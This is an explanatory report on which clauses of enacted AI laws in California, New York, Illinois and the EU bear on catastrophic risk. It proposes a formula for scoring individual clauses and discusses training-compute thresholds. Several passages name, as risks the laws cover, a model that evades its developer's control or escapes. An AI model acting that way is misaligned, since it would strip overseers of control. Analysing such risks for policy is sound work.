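# Which provisions in enacted AI laws bear on catastrophic risk

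## What do AI laws mean by catastrophic risk, and which laws are examined here?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) law, meaning the statutes, regulations and official codes that govern how people build, sell and use AI systems, concerns harms to individuals, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself. A much smaller part concerns harm on the scale of a terrorist attack or an industrial disaster, which the most capable models might cause by helping somebody build a weapon or by escaping human control. Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding laws that address this larger danger. The American states call it "catastrophic risk" and the EU calls it "systemic risk", but the terms have different meanings.

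In the United States, states have passed most of the AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Two of those 268 laws, passed by California and New York in 2025, set general safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Connecticut added a narrow clause protecting whistleblowers at these companies. Illinois signed its own safety law five days after the count closed. In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) still named only California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws.

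Other trackers give different totals because they define AI laws differently and stop counting at different dates. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* put the 2025 figure at 144, up from 99 in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), working from an earlier MultiState tally of 136, found that only 26 of those laws regulated AI companies directly. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sorts most AI regulation into six areas: automated decisions, companion chatbots, surveillance pricing, deepfakes made without the subject's consent, AI in licensed professions, and frontier models. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are one of the six areas but account for a very small share of the laws, whichever total is used. Companion chatbots, by comparison, were the subject of 14 laws in the first half of 2026.

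### The definition in the state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first law of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two states copied most of its wording. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

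The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. On scale, the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or property losses above $1 billion, and it must come from a single incident. On cause, the developer's work with the model (building it, storing it, using it or releasing it) must contribute materially to the harm. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Finally, the model must do one of these things:

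- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or, again without oversight, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks that come from information people can already find in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination of the model with other software where the model's own contribution was not material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final vote, also lists an exclusion for falls in share value, which do not count as damage to property. The committee traced several of these exemptions to late amendments that responded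 to the bill's opponents.

Some serious harms may fall outside this definition. If criminals used a model to commit a million frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold, so the state would have to persuade a court that the whole campaign was one incident. If a gang steered a model step by step through an attack that shut down a region's hospitals, the attack might not qualify under the second item on the list, which covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. A court might hold that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful", but the act does not specify whose oversight counts. It also leaves "serious injury" and "cyberattack" undefined, and gives no figure for how likely a harm must be before it becomes a "material" risk. Until someone litigates, developers will make most of these judgments themselves.

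The definition applies only to frontier models. In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. The number of operations used in training is called training compute. Lawmakers use it as a rough measure of capability because developers can estimate it in advance and it tends to rise with what a model can do. A company that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

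The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) and the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both repeat the 50-person and $1 billion figures. New York's definition is partly circular as summarized in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), because a model's escape from control counts only if it happens in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives different figures for New York, a 100-person threshold and a test based on $100 million in computing costs. Those match the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. Wiley describes the act as Governor Kathy Hochul amended it in March 2026, which is the version to rely on.

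### The definition in the EU

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general statute on AI, uses a wider and looser concept called systemic risk. Article 3 ties this risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the companies that build products on top of a model.

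The EU definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The million small frauds would probably qualify, and so might discrimination against large numbers of job applicants, which would not be a catastrophe under California's definition. Without a threshold, a developer cannot work out from the text alone how bad a harm has to be. The EU definition covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialised model that only designs proteins, however dangerous its output. The state laws have the same gap. A disaster confined to another continent might also fall outside the EU definition because it might not affect the EU market, whereas California's definition does not depend on where the victims live. Most government use falls outside both laws, since SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence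 or national security purposes.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, narrows the idea considerably. Its safety chapter names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three resemble California's list, but the code's cyber risk includes help that a model gives to human attackers. The code therefore clearly covers the attack on the hospitals, while it is doubtful that SB 53 does. The state laws have no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

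### Statutes, orders, rules and codes

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds the people and companies it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. SB 53 is a statute. EU "regulations" such as the AI Act are also statutes, despite the name, and apply directly in every member state.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under them. It does not normally bind private companies directly, and a successor can withdraw it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told several departments and security agencies to take a more active role in addressing AI risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads it as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with the industry.

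Statutes can also give agencies the power to write rules, which bind companies much as the statutes do. California's privacy agency has used such a power to regulate automated decisions in areas like employment and housing. The RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules, including further reporting duties, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

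A code of practice is weaker because companies choose whether to follow it. Following the EU code gives them an accepted way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that declines still has those duties and must show compliance by other means.

### The laws and their dates

The table lists the laws that bear on catastrophic risk, or that people sometimes say do. For the Asian laws, the first date is that of promulgation or the final vote, because signature is not always the decisive step.

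| Law | Signed or adopted | In force | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), frontier models | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York), frontier models | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois), frontier models | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives reports |
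| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024; amended 8 July 2026 | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages | AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for other systems |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| AI Promotion Act (Japan) | 4 June 2025 | 4 June 2025; fully from 1 September 2025 | Cabinet-level AI headquarters, without penalties |
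| Cybersecurity Law as amended (China) | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence (Vietnam) | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| SB 243 (California), companion chatbots | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, through private lawsuits |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US federal), intimate deepfakes | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025; removal duty for platforms from 19 May 2026 | Department of Justice; Federal Trade Commission |
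| HB 149 (Texas), discrimination and other harmful uses | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| HB 3773 (Illinois), AI in employment decisions | 9 August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights |

Colorado's legislation also belongs with the laws on automated decisions. Its 2024 AI act was the broadest state law against algorithmic discrimination, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with narrower rules.

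As of 6 December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state frontier laws in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of the Illinois act. Illinois developers do not have to publish a safety framework, the document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, until 1 January 2028, when yearly audits also begin. The most demanding clauses in any of the three laws are therefore more than a year away. Connecticut's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers took effect on 1 October 2026, and companies there must have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027. Because dates vary even within one act, it makes more sense to score clauses than whole laws.

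The EU timetable is more complicated because the EU changed it this summer. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, days before a large part of the AI Act, covering "high-risk" systems, was due to apply. These are AI systems used in sensitive settings such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to comply, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

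Other parts of the Omnibus apply sooner. New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A grace period for watermarking ended the same day. Until then, generators of synthetic media already on the market before August did not have to mark their output as artificial.

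The Omnibus did not delay the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which matters more for catastrophic risk than what it did delay. White & Case notes that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, and those duties are in a different chapter. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine the providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, sole charge of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and clarified the office's inspection powers. The delay does reduce protection against catastrophic risk in one area, critical infrastructure. Some stand-alone high-risk systems help run services such as electricity and water supply, where a failure could injure many people at once, and the AI Act's main safety requirements for stand-alone high-risk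 systems will not apply for another year.

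## How can a single clause be scored for its effect on catastrophic risk?

A legal duty can make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe in four ways. It can change what a developer does, for instance by forcing a company to find out, before releasing a model, whether it helps people make nerve agents. It can give a government information in time to act, such as news that thieves have copied a model. It can let other people detect a breach, as audits and whistleblower protections do. And it can make a breach damaging enough to the company that it would rather comply.

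This scoring method is new, though it borrows several parts from earlier work. The scorer first decides whether a clause could help prevent a catastrophe, then grades whom it binds, how much it requires, whether anyone could catch a breach, and what penalty a breach would bring. A formula turns the grades into a score between 0 and 1, which is not a probability. Nobody can check the scores against outcomes, because there is no record of the disasters a law has prevented. But each grade is visible, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the score.

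Laws often put a duty in one section, the definitions it relies on in another and the fines in a third. The method treats these as one unit, so a duty's grades take its penalty into account. When a clause gives an authority a power, such as ordering a model off the market, the grades describe what the authority can require of the developer.

### The five grades

The pathway grade rates how directly a clause would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. It is 2 (direct) when obeying the clause would itself prevent or limit the harm, or would give the necessary information to somebody able to act on it in time. A duty to report can therefore be direct if officials with the power to intervene receive the report soon enough. The grade is 1 (indirect) when the benefit depends on a further choice that no law requires, or when the clause addresses a different harm and helps with catastrophe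 as a side effect. For example, a rule that hospital software must keep activity logs would be indirect, because the logs might one day help investigators trace a model that had escaped its developer's control. The grade is 0 when nobody can describe a plausible series of steps from the clause to a lower risk.

The other four grades run from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction |
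|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Binds no frontier developer | Requires nothing | Nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied | None |
| 1 | Binds some | Disclose or report | Only insiders can tell | Weak |
| 2 | Binds most, with gaps | Follow measures the developer chose | An authority can demand information | Fixed fines |
| 3 | Binds all, including for internal use | Meet an outside standard, or refrain from something | Independent inspection or testing | Fines scaled to turnover, or power to stop a release |

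A clause scores 3 for coverage only if it applies to models that a company uses internally, because a developer can run a powerful model for months before releasing it. A clause that takes effect only on release misses that period, when the model could already escape or be stolen.

A duty to follow the developer's own safety measures scores lower for demand than a duty to meet an outside standard, because the developer can write weak measures or weaken them later. A ban scores 3 because it leaves the company no discretion.

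A duty scores 1 for checkability, the second-lowest grade, if employees would know about a breach and could reveal it to outsiders. It scores 0 if it is so vague or so private that even an employee's tip would not establish a breach, as with a duty to "consider" safety.

For sanctions, "weak" covers remedies that cost a company little, such as a warning, a public notice or an order to comply next time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a set of criteria for judging countries' AI policies, uses a similar scale, from no penalties through weak or unclear ones to a full range that includes measures against serious violations. The top grade here instead requires a penalty that grows with the company's size or can halt its product. A fixed fine of $1 million would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but would cost a developer with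 $50 billion only 0.002%.

### The formula

The provision score combines the grades as follows:

score = (pathway ÷ 2) × (coverage × demand × checkability × sanction)^(1/4) ÷ 3

A clause's score is the geometric mean of its four grades (the fourth root of their product), divided by 3, the highest possible grade, and multiplied by half the pathway grade. Multiplying by half the pathway grade leaves the score unchanged for a direct clause, halves it for an indirect one and reduces it to zero where there is no pathway. The geometric mean is a kind of average that falls sharply when one of the numbers is low. Taking the root keeps the score on the same scale as the grades. Without it, a direct clause with grades of 2, 1, 1 and 2 would score 4 out of 81, or 0.05, which would make a modest but useful duty look worthless.

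Multiplying the four grades suits this subject because each depends on the others for its effect, so a clause that gets zero on any of them should score zero overall. A company has little reason to fear a large fine if it expects not to be caught, or an inspector if it expects no fine. A strict standard achieves nothing if it binds no frontier developer.

Adding the grades lets high ones make up for a low one. A clause that binds every developer, sets a strict outside standard and requires independent inspections, but has no consequence for noncompliance, would be graded 3, 3, 3 and 0. Addition gives it 9 out of 12, or 0.75, which makes it look strong, while the formula gives it 0. The two methods barely differ when the grades are close together. For example, grades of 2, 1, 1 and 2 come to 0.50 by addition and 0.47 by the formula.

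Some published indices score laws by adding up points for their provisions. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, gives countries one point for the power to order a correction, two for removal of content, three for fines and five for imprisonment. Adding works for measuring how much a state can do to its citizens, because each extra power makes the state more intrusive whether or not it has the others. The parts of a safety duty depend more on one another, so a missing part can undermine the rest.

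*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also uses a geometric mean, to mark down groups of documents that mention a topic often but superficially. It adds a small floor so that a complete lack of detail does not reduce the whole score to zero. The formula here has no floor, because a zero on any factor is meant to make the whole score zero. This undervalues laws without penalties, which companies sometimes obey to protect their reputations or because a court might later treat disobedience as evidence of negligence.

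The lowest possible score for a direct clause, with a 1 in every column, is 0.33, so a score of 0.47 is near the bottom of the range for direct clauses. Indirect clauses score from 0.17 to 0.5, so no clause scores between 0 and 0.17. Raising a grade from 1 to 2 increases the score by 19%, while raising it from 2 to 3 increases it by 11%, so an improvement counts for more where a clause is weak.

The formula's equal weighting of the four grades is a judgment call. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that no set of weights is neutral and that the best a scorer can do is publish them. For a clause graded 2, 1, 1 and 2, doubling the weight of any one grade moves the score from 0.47 to somewhere between 0.44 and 0.51. The effect is larger when the grades are more uneven, but a clause with a zero grade scores zero under any positive weights.

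### Two invented clauses

Suppose a law requires every chatbot offered to the public to announce that it is a machine. The duty binds most frontier developers, though not for internal use, so coverage is 2. It requires only disclosure, so demand is 1. Anyone can check compliance by opening the chatbot, so checkability is 3. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, so sanction is also 3. But the announcement doesn't hinder a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, since he already knows he is talking to a machine, and it doesn't make a model easier to control. The pathway grade is therefore 0, which makes the clause's overall score 0.

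If the method added all five grades, this clause would get 9 of 14 possible points and the next example would get 8.

Suppose a law requires large developers to tell a state agency within 15 days when a model escapes their control or somebody steals it, and the maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. The pathway is direct (2), because a warning could let officials alert other companies or track down the stolen copy. Coverage is 2, because smaller frontier developers are exempt. Demand is 1, because the company only has to report. Checkability is 1, because the agency would not learn about an unreported theft unless an employee mentioned it. Sanction is 2, because the fine is fixed. The product of the four grades is 4, its fourth root is 1.41, and the score is 0.47.

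By the same arithmetic, replacing the fixed fine with one scaled to turnover would raise the clause's score to 0.52. Letting independent inspectors look for unreported incidents would raise it to 0.62, because checkability was one of the clause's two weakest points.

### Ranges and dates

Careful readers will disagree about how to grade some clauses. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people halt AI agents that misbehave, two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a first screening but on only 60% when they judged whether stopping the agent had been feasible. Judging how a duty might prevent a disaster is probably at least as hard. When a grade is open to reasonable dispute, the clause therefore gets low, central and high scores. The low score uses the lower value of every disputed grade, and the high score uses the higher value.

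For the invented reporting duty, a sceptic might say that the agency has no staff to act on a report within days, which makes the pathway indirect and halves the score to 0.24. An optimist might answer that the attorney general could subpoena the company's records, which raises checkability to 2 and the score to 0.56. That range is wide on a scale from 0 to 1, and ranking two clauses whose ranges mostly overlap would be a mistake. The range also somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because few readers will be pessimistic on every point.

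Each clause also gets two scores. The "as written" score assumes that the clause is fully in force, while the "today" score is 0 if the clause does not yet apply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' readiness for AI risks, similarly uses one indicator for binding rules in force and another for legislation that is adopted but not yet effective, or still before the legislature.

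Parts of a clause can also take effect at different times. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. During that year the sanction grade would have been 0, and so would the score for "today", which counts only what the law can already make a company do. That score would understate the duties' effect if companies spent the year preparing for the fines, as some probably did. Illinois developers may likewise hire auditors well before 2028.

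### Earlier efforts to code AI laws

Researchers have been sorting AI laws into categories for several years, and their datasets are far larger than the set of clauses scored here. These datasets are mainly meant to show which subjects lawmakers write about, and none includes ratings of whether individual duties would prevent a mass-casualty event.

Much of this work builds on AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built with researchers at Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the archive at its launch in July 2024, when it held 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of them US federal laws or regulations or parts of them. Annotators read each document and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks a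 document addresses, the harms it is meant to prevent, the methods it uses, the incentives it offers for compliance and the sectors it concerns. A second annotator then reviews the whole record and settles disagreements with the first. The archive is still growing, and the Emerging Technology Observatory released version 1.30 of the *AGORA Dataset* in June 2026.

AGORA makes it easy to find relevant clauses by searching for topics such as incident reporting or fines, because its annotators now tag long documents piece by piece and mark passages with no practical effect, such as preambles. But the tags give little indication of scale. The code for harm to physical health or safety covers any death, injury or shortened life, and the codebook's sample text concerns a medical device that detects lesions in the gut. A rule about that device and a rule about bioweapons could have the same tag.

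According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators tag each segment on its own, without the definitions that its terms have elsewhere in the law. A segment ordering developers to report a "critical safety incident" might therefore carry no tag for physical harm, even if the law defines that phrase only in terms of deaths. The status "enacted" also includes laws that have yet to take effect. The archive's coverage of state laws may be incomplete because it collects them case by case, and three of the most important laws on catastrophic risk are state laws.

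### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of pages takes people a long time, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. This approach has some support in law. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2024 article by Jonathan Choi, who found that GPT-4 coded legal texts about as well as people did.

The largest project of this kind is the governance map of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of the dangers that scholars attribute to AI. The group sorts these dangers into 24 types, and a language model grades every AGORA document on each type. A grade of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 means it describes measures against the risk in some detail, usually a paragraph or more. To choose the model, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and picked Claude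 Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. By March 2026 the map covered more than 1,000 documents.

The test covered only six documents, and the team is still working on a fuller one. The team has found that the model tends to report coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. A note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sets aside as unreliable the result that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, because the model did not properly interpret that category.

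Hung and colleagues used the map to examine 684 federal documents with activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Three of the 24 risk types come close to the harms in the state definitions of catastrophic risk:

| Risk type | Documents mentioning it | Documents covering it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
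| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |

About 7% of the documents deal with weapons and mass harm in any depth, and about 1.5% with AI that pursues its own goals. These figures show fairly well how rarely federal documents discuss such dangers at length, but they are a poor measure of enacted law, because the 684 documents include bills that never passed, and each document counts once whether it is a minor proposal or a major executive order. The study also leaves out state law. Hung and colleagues warn that detailed documents do not necessarily lead to effective governance, and that classified national security documents may be missing.

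Carvão and colleagues wrote scoring guides for five policy goals, including safety and national security, and divided each goal into weighted parts. Under safety and national security, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. Their software cuts a law into overlapping 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to the description of each part, and keeps the best match. They developed it on 91 selected policies and then ran it on 883 AGORA documents. They also asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to score policies with the same guides, as a busy legislative aide might.

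Most of the similarity scores fell between 40 and 65 out of 100. The 20 policies that the team had picked as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7 on average) than on safety and security itself (53.3). Carvão and colleagues see this as a sign that the two goals overlap, since cybersecurity serves both, though they accept that the software may also compress scores into a narrow range. In either case, a score of 53 is weak evidence about any particular law. A more basic problem for catastrophic risk, as they acknowledge, is that the software detects a clause's topic but not its legal effect. A clause that exempts developers from testing could score as well as one that requires it. Several of the 24 specialists they interviewed raised the same concern about enforcement, and one suggested adding a line on enforcement to every scoring guide. The sanction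 grade follows that suggestion.

### Coding single provisions and grading enforcement

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the unit of analysis used here. It collects individual provisions from 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A language model helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The provisions cover assessing large-scale risk, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. The paper includes provisions on loss of control over a system, or on substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, however general their wording. The state definitions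 of catastrophic risk also include both of these dangers.

Only 22% of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so in most places an authority has to wait until somebody misuses a model. Schwab and colleagues also recorded absences, such as when a full search of a country's laws turned up no duty to report incidents, so readers can distinguish a country without such a duty from one that nobody examined. A pathway grade of 0 likewise records that somebody read the clause and found no route to catastrophe.

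The study cannot be used to rank clauses by their effect on catastrophic risk. It leaves out defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It also creates one record for each section of a law, so a country with ten vague sections has more records than a country with one strict section.

The nearest precedent for the grades is *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 types of risk. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including some measures to address it and 3 for adding enforcement. The average across all 609 combinations of document and risk was 0.64. Only 2% scored a 3, nearly all of them in the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

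That scale scores a rule's content and its enforcement together, so a detailed promise can outscore a plain legal duty. On alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people intend and remain under their authority), Anthropic's voluntary safety policy averaged 2.3 and the EU AI Act 1.3, even though a company can rewrite its own policy at any time without being fined. Grading demand and sanction separately prevents this, because a promise without a sanction scores 0.

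If the leading companies already have detailed safety policies, a law requiring such policies will change little from day to day, however well it scores. It matters when a company wants to drop a burdensome precaution, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model, but would break the law by doing so. The grades measure how firmly the law would hold the company to the precaution in that situation, but not how often the situation will arise.

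## Which developers and models do the rules reach?

Each of these laws defines whom it binds, mainly by how much computation went into training a model and, in the American states, by how much revenue the company has.

### The thresholds

In California, New York and Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and companies under the same control had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the three states share these thresholds, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

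The revenue limit also determines who can be fined. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers, as do the main penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A smaller developer that hid an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine for it.

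The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and it has no revenue limit. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

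The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The state laws give no official a comparable power, so they don't cover a dangerous model below 10^26 unless a legislature changes the definition.

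### How later training counts

Developers do a growing share of training after the main run, through fine-tuning on specialised material and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The state acts count all of this later training toward a model's total operations. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model. In the EU, later training by the original provider also counts as part of the same model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

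The rules are looser for a company that modifies somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so few modifiers will come close to that threshold.

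Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. It is less clear whether the act covers a company that retrains such a model. Compute from the original training run counts toward the threshold for a frontier model, but a frontier developer is somebody who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which probably excludes those who modify a model with little compute. If so, somebody who downloads a frontier model and strips out its safety training would have no duties as a developer under any of the four laws.

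### Estimating one model's training compute

Developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × operations per chip per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a useful example because it lies near the state threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Take 60,000 chips and 120 days, which is 2,880 hours or about 10.4 million seconds. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If utilisation was 35%, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

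60,000 × 10.4 million × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26

That is about twice the state threshold and 22 times the EU one. With 40,000 chips and 90 days, the estimate falls to 1.1 × 10^26. Also lowering utilisation to 30% brings it to 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold in all three state laws. No plausible combination of these assumptions puts the model below the EU threshold.

In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state threshold. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI presumably knows the true number, but an attorney general would need the company's records to prove which side of the threshold the model is on.

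### How many models are above each threshold

The same list, which ends with models from mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might exceed that level. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26).

The numbers should be considerably higher by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030. On Epoch AI's figures, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Larger runs may have gone unreported. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

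Official lists should eventually replace some of this guesswork. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, and New York's new office must publish the names of large frontier developers that file the required disclosure statements.

Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest training run when it is set will be a tenth the size of the largest run about 17 months later. The fixed thresholds will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and regulators will have to supervise them all or raise the thresholds.

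### Capable models below the threshold

For catastrophic risk, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a safe one. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

Better training methods make the latter condition less likely to hold, because developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a figure reproduced in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI needed less compute overall because it concentrated on improving the model after the main training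 run. If the estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, was not a frontier model under SB 53, though OpenAI was probably a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. The safety framework has to cover only a company's frontier models, so the act would not have required OpenAI to apply its framework to its best model. Grok 4 is further evidence of the mismatch between compute and ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run.

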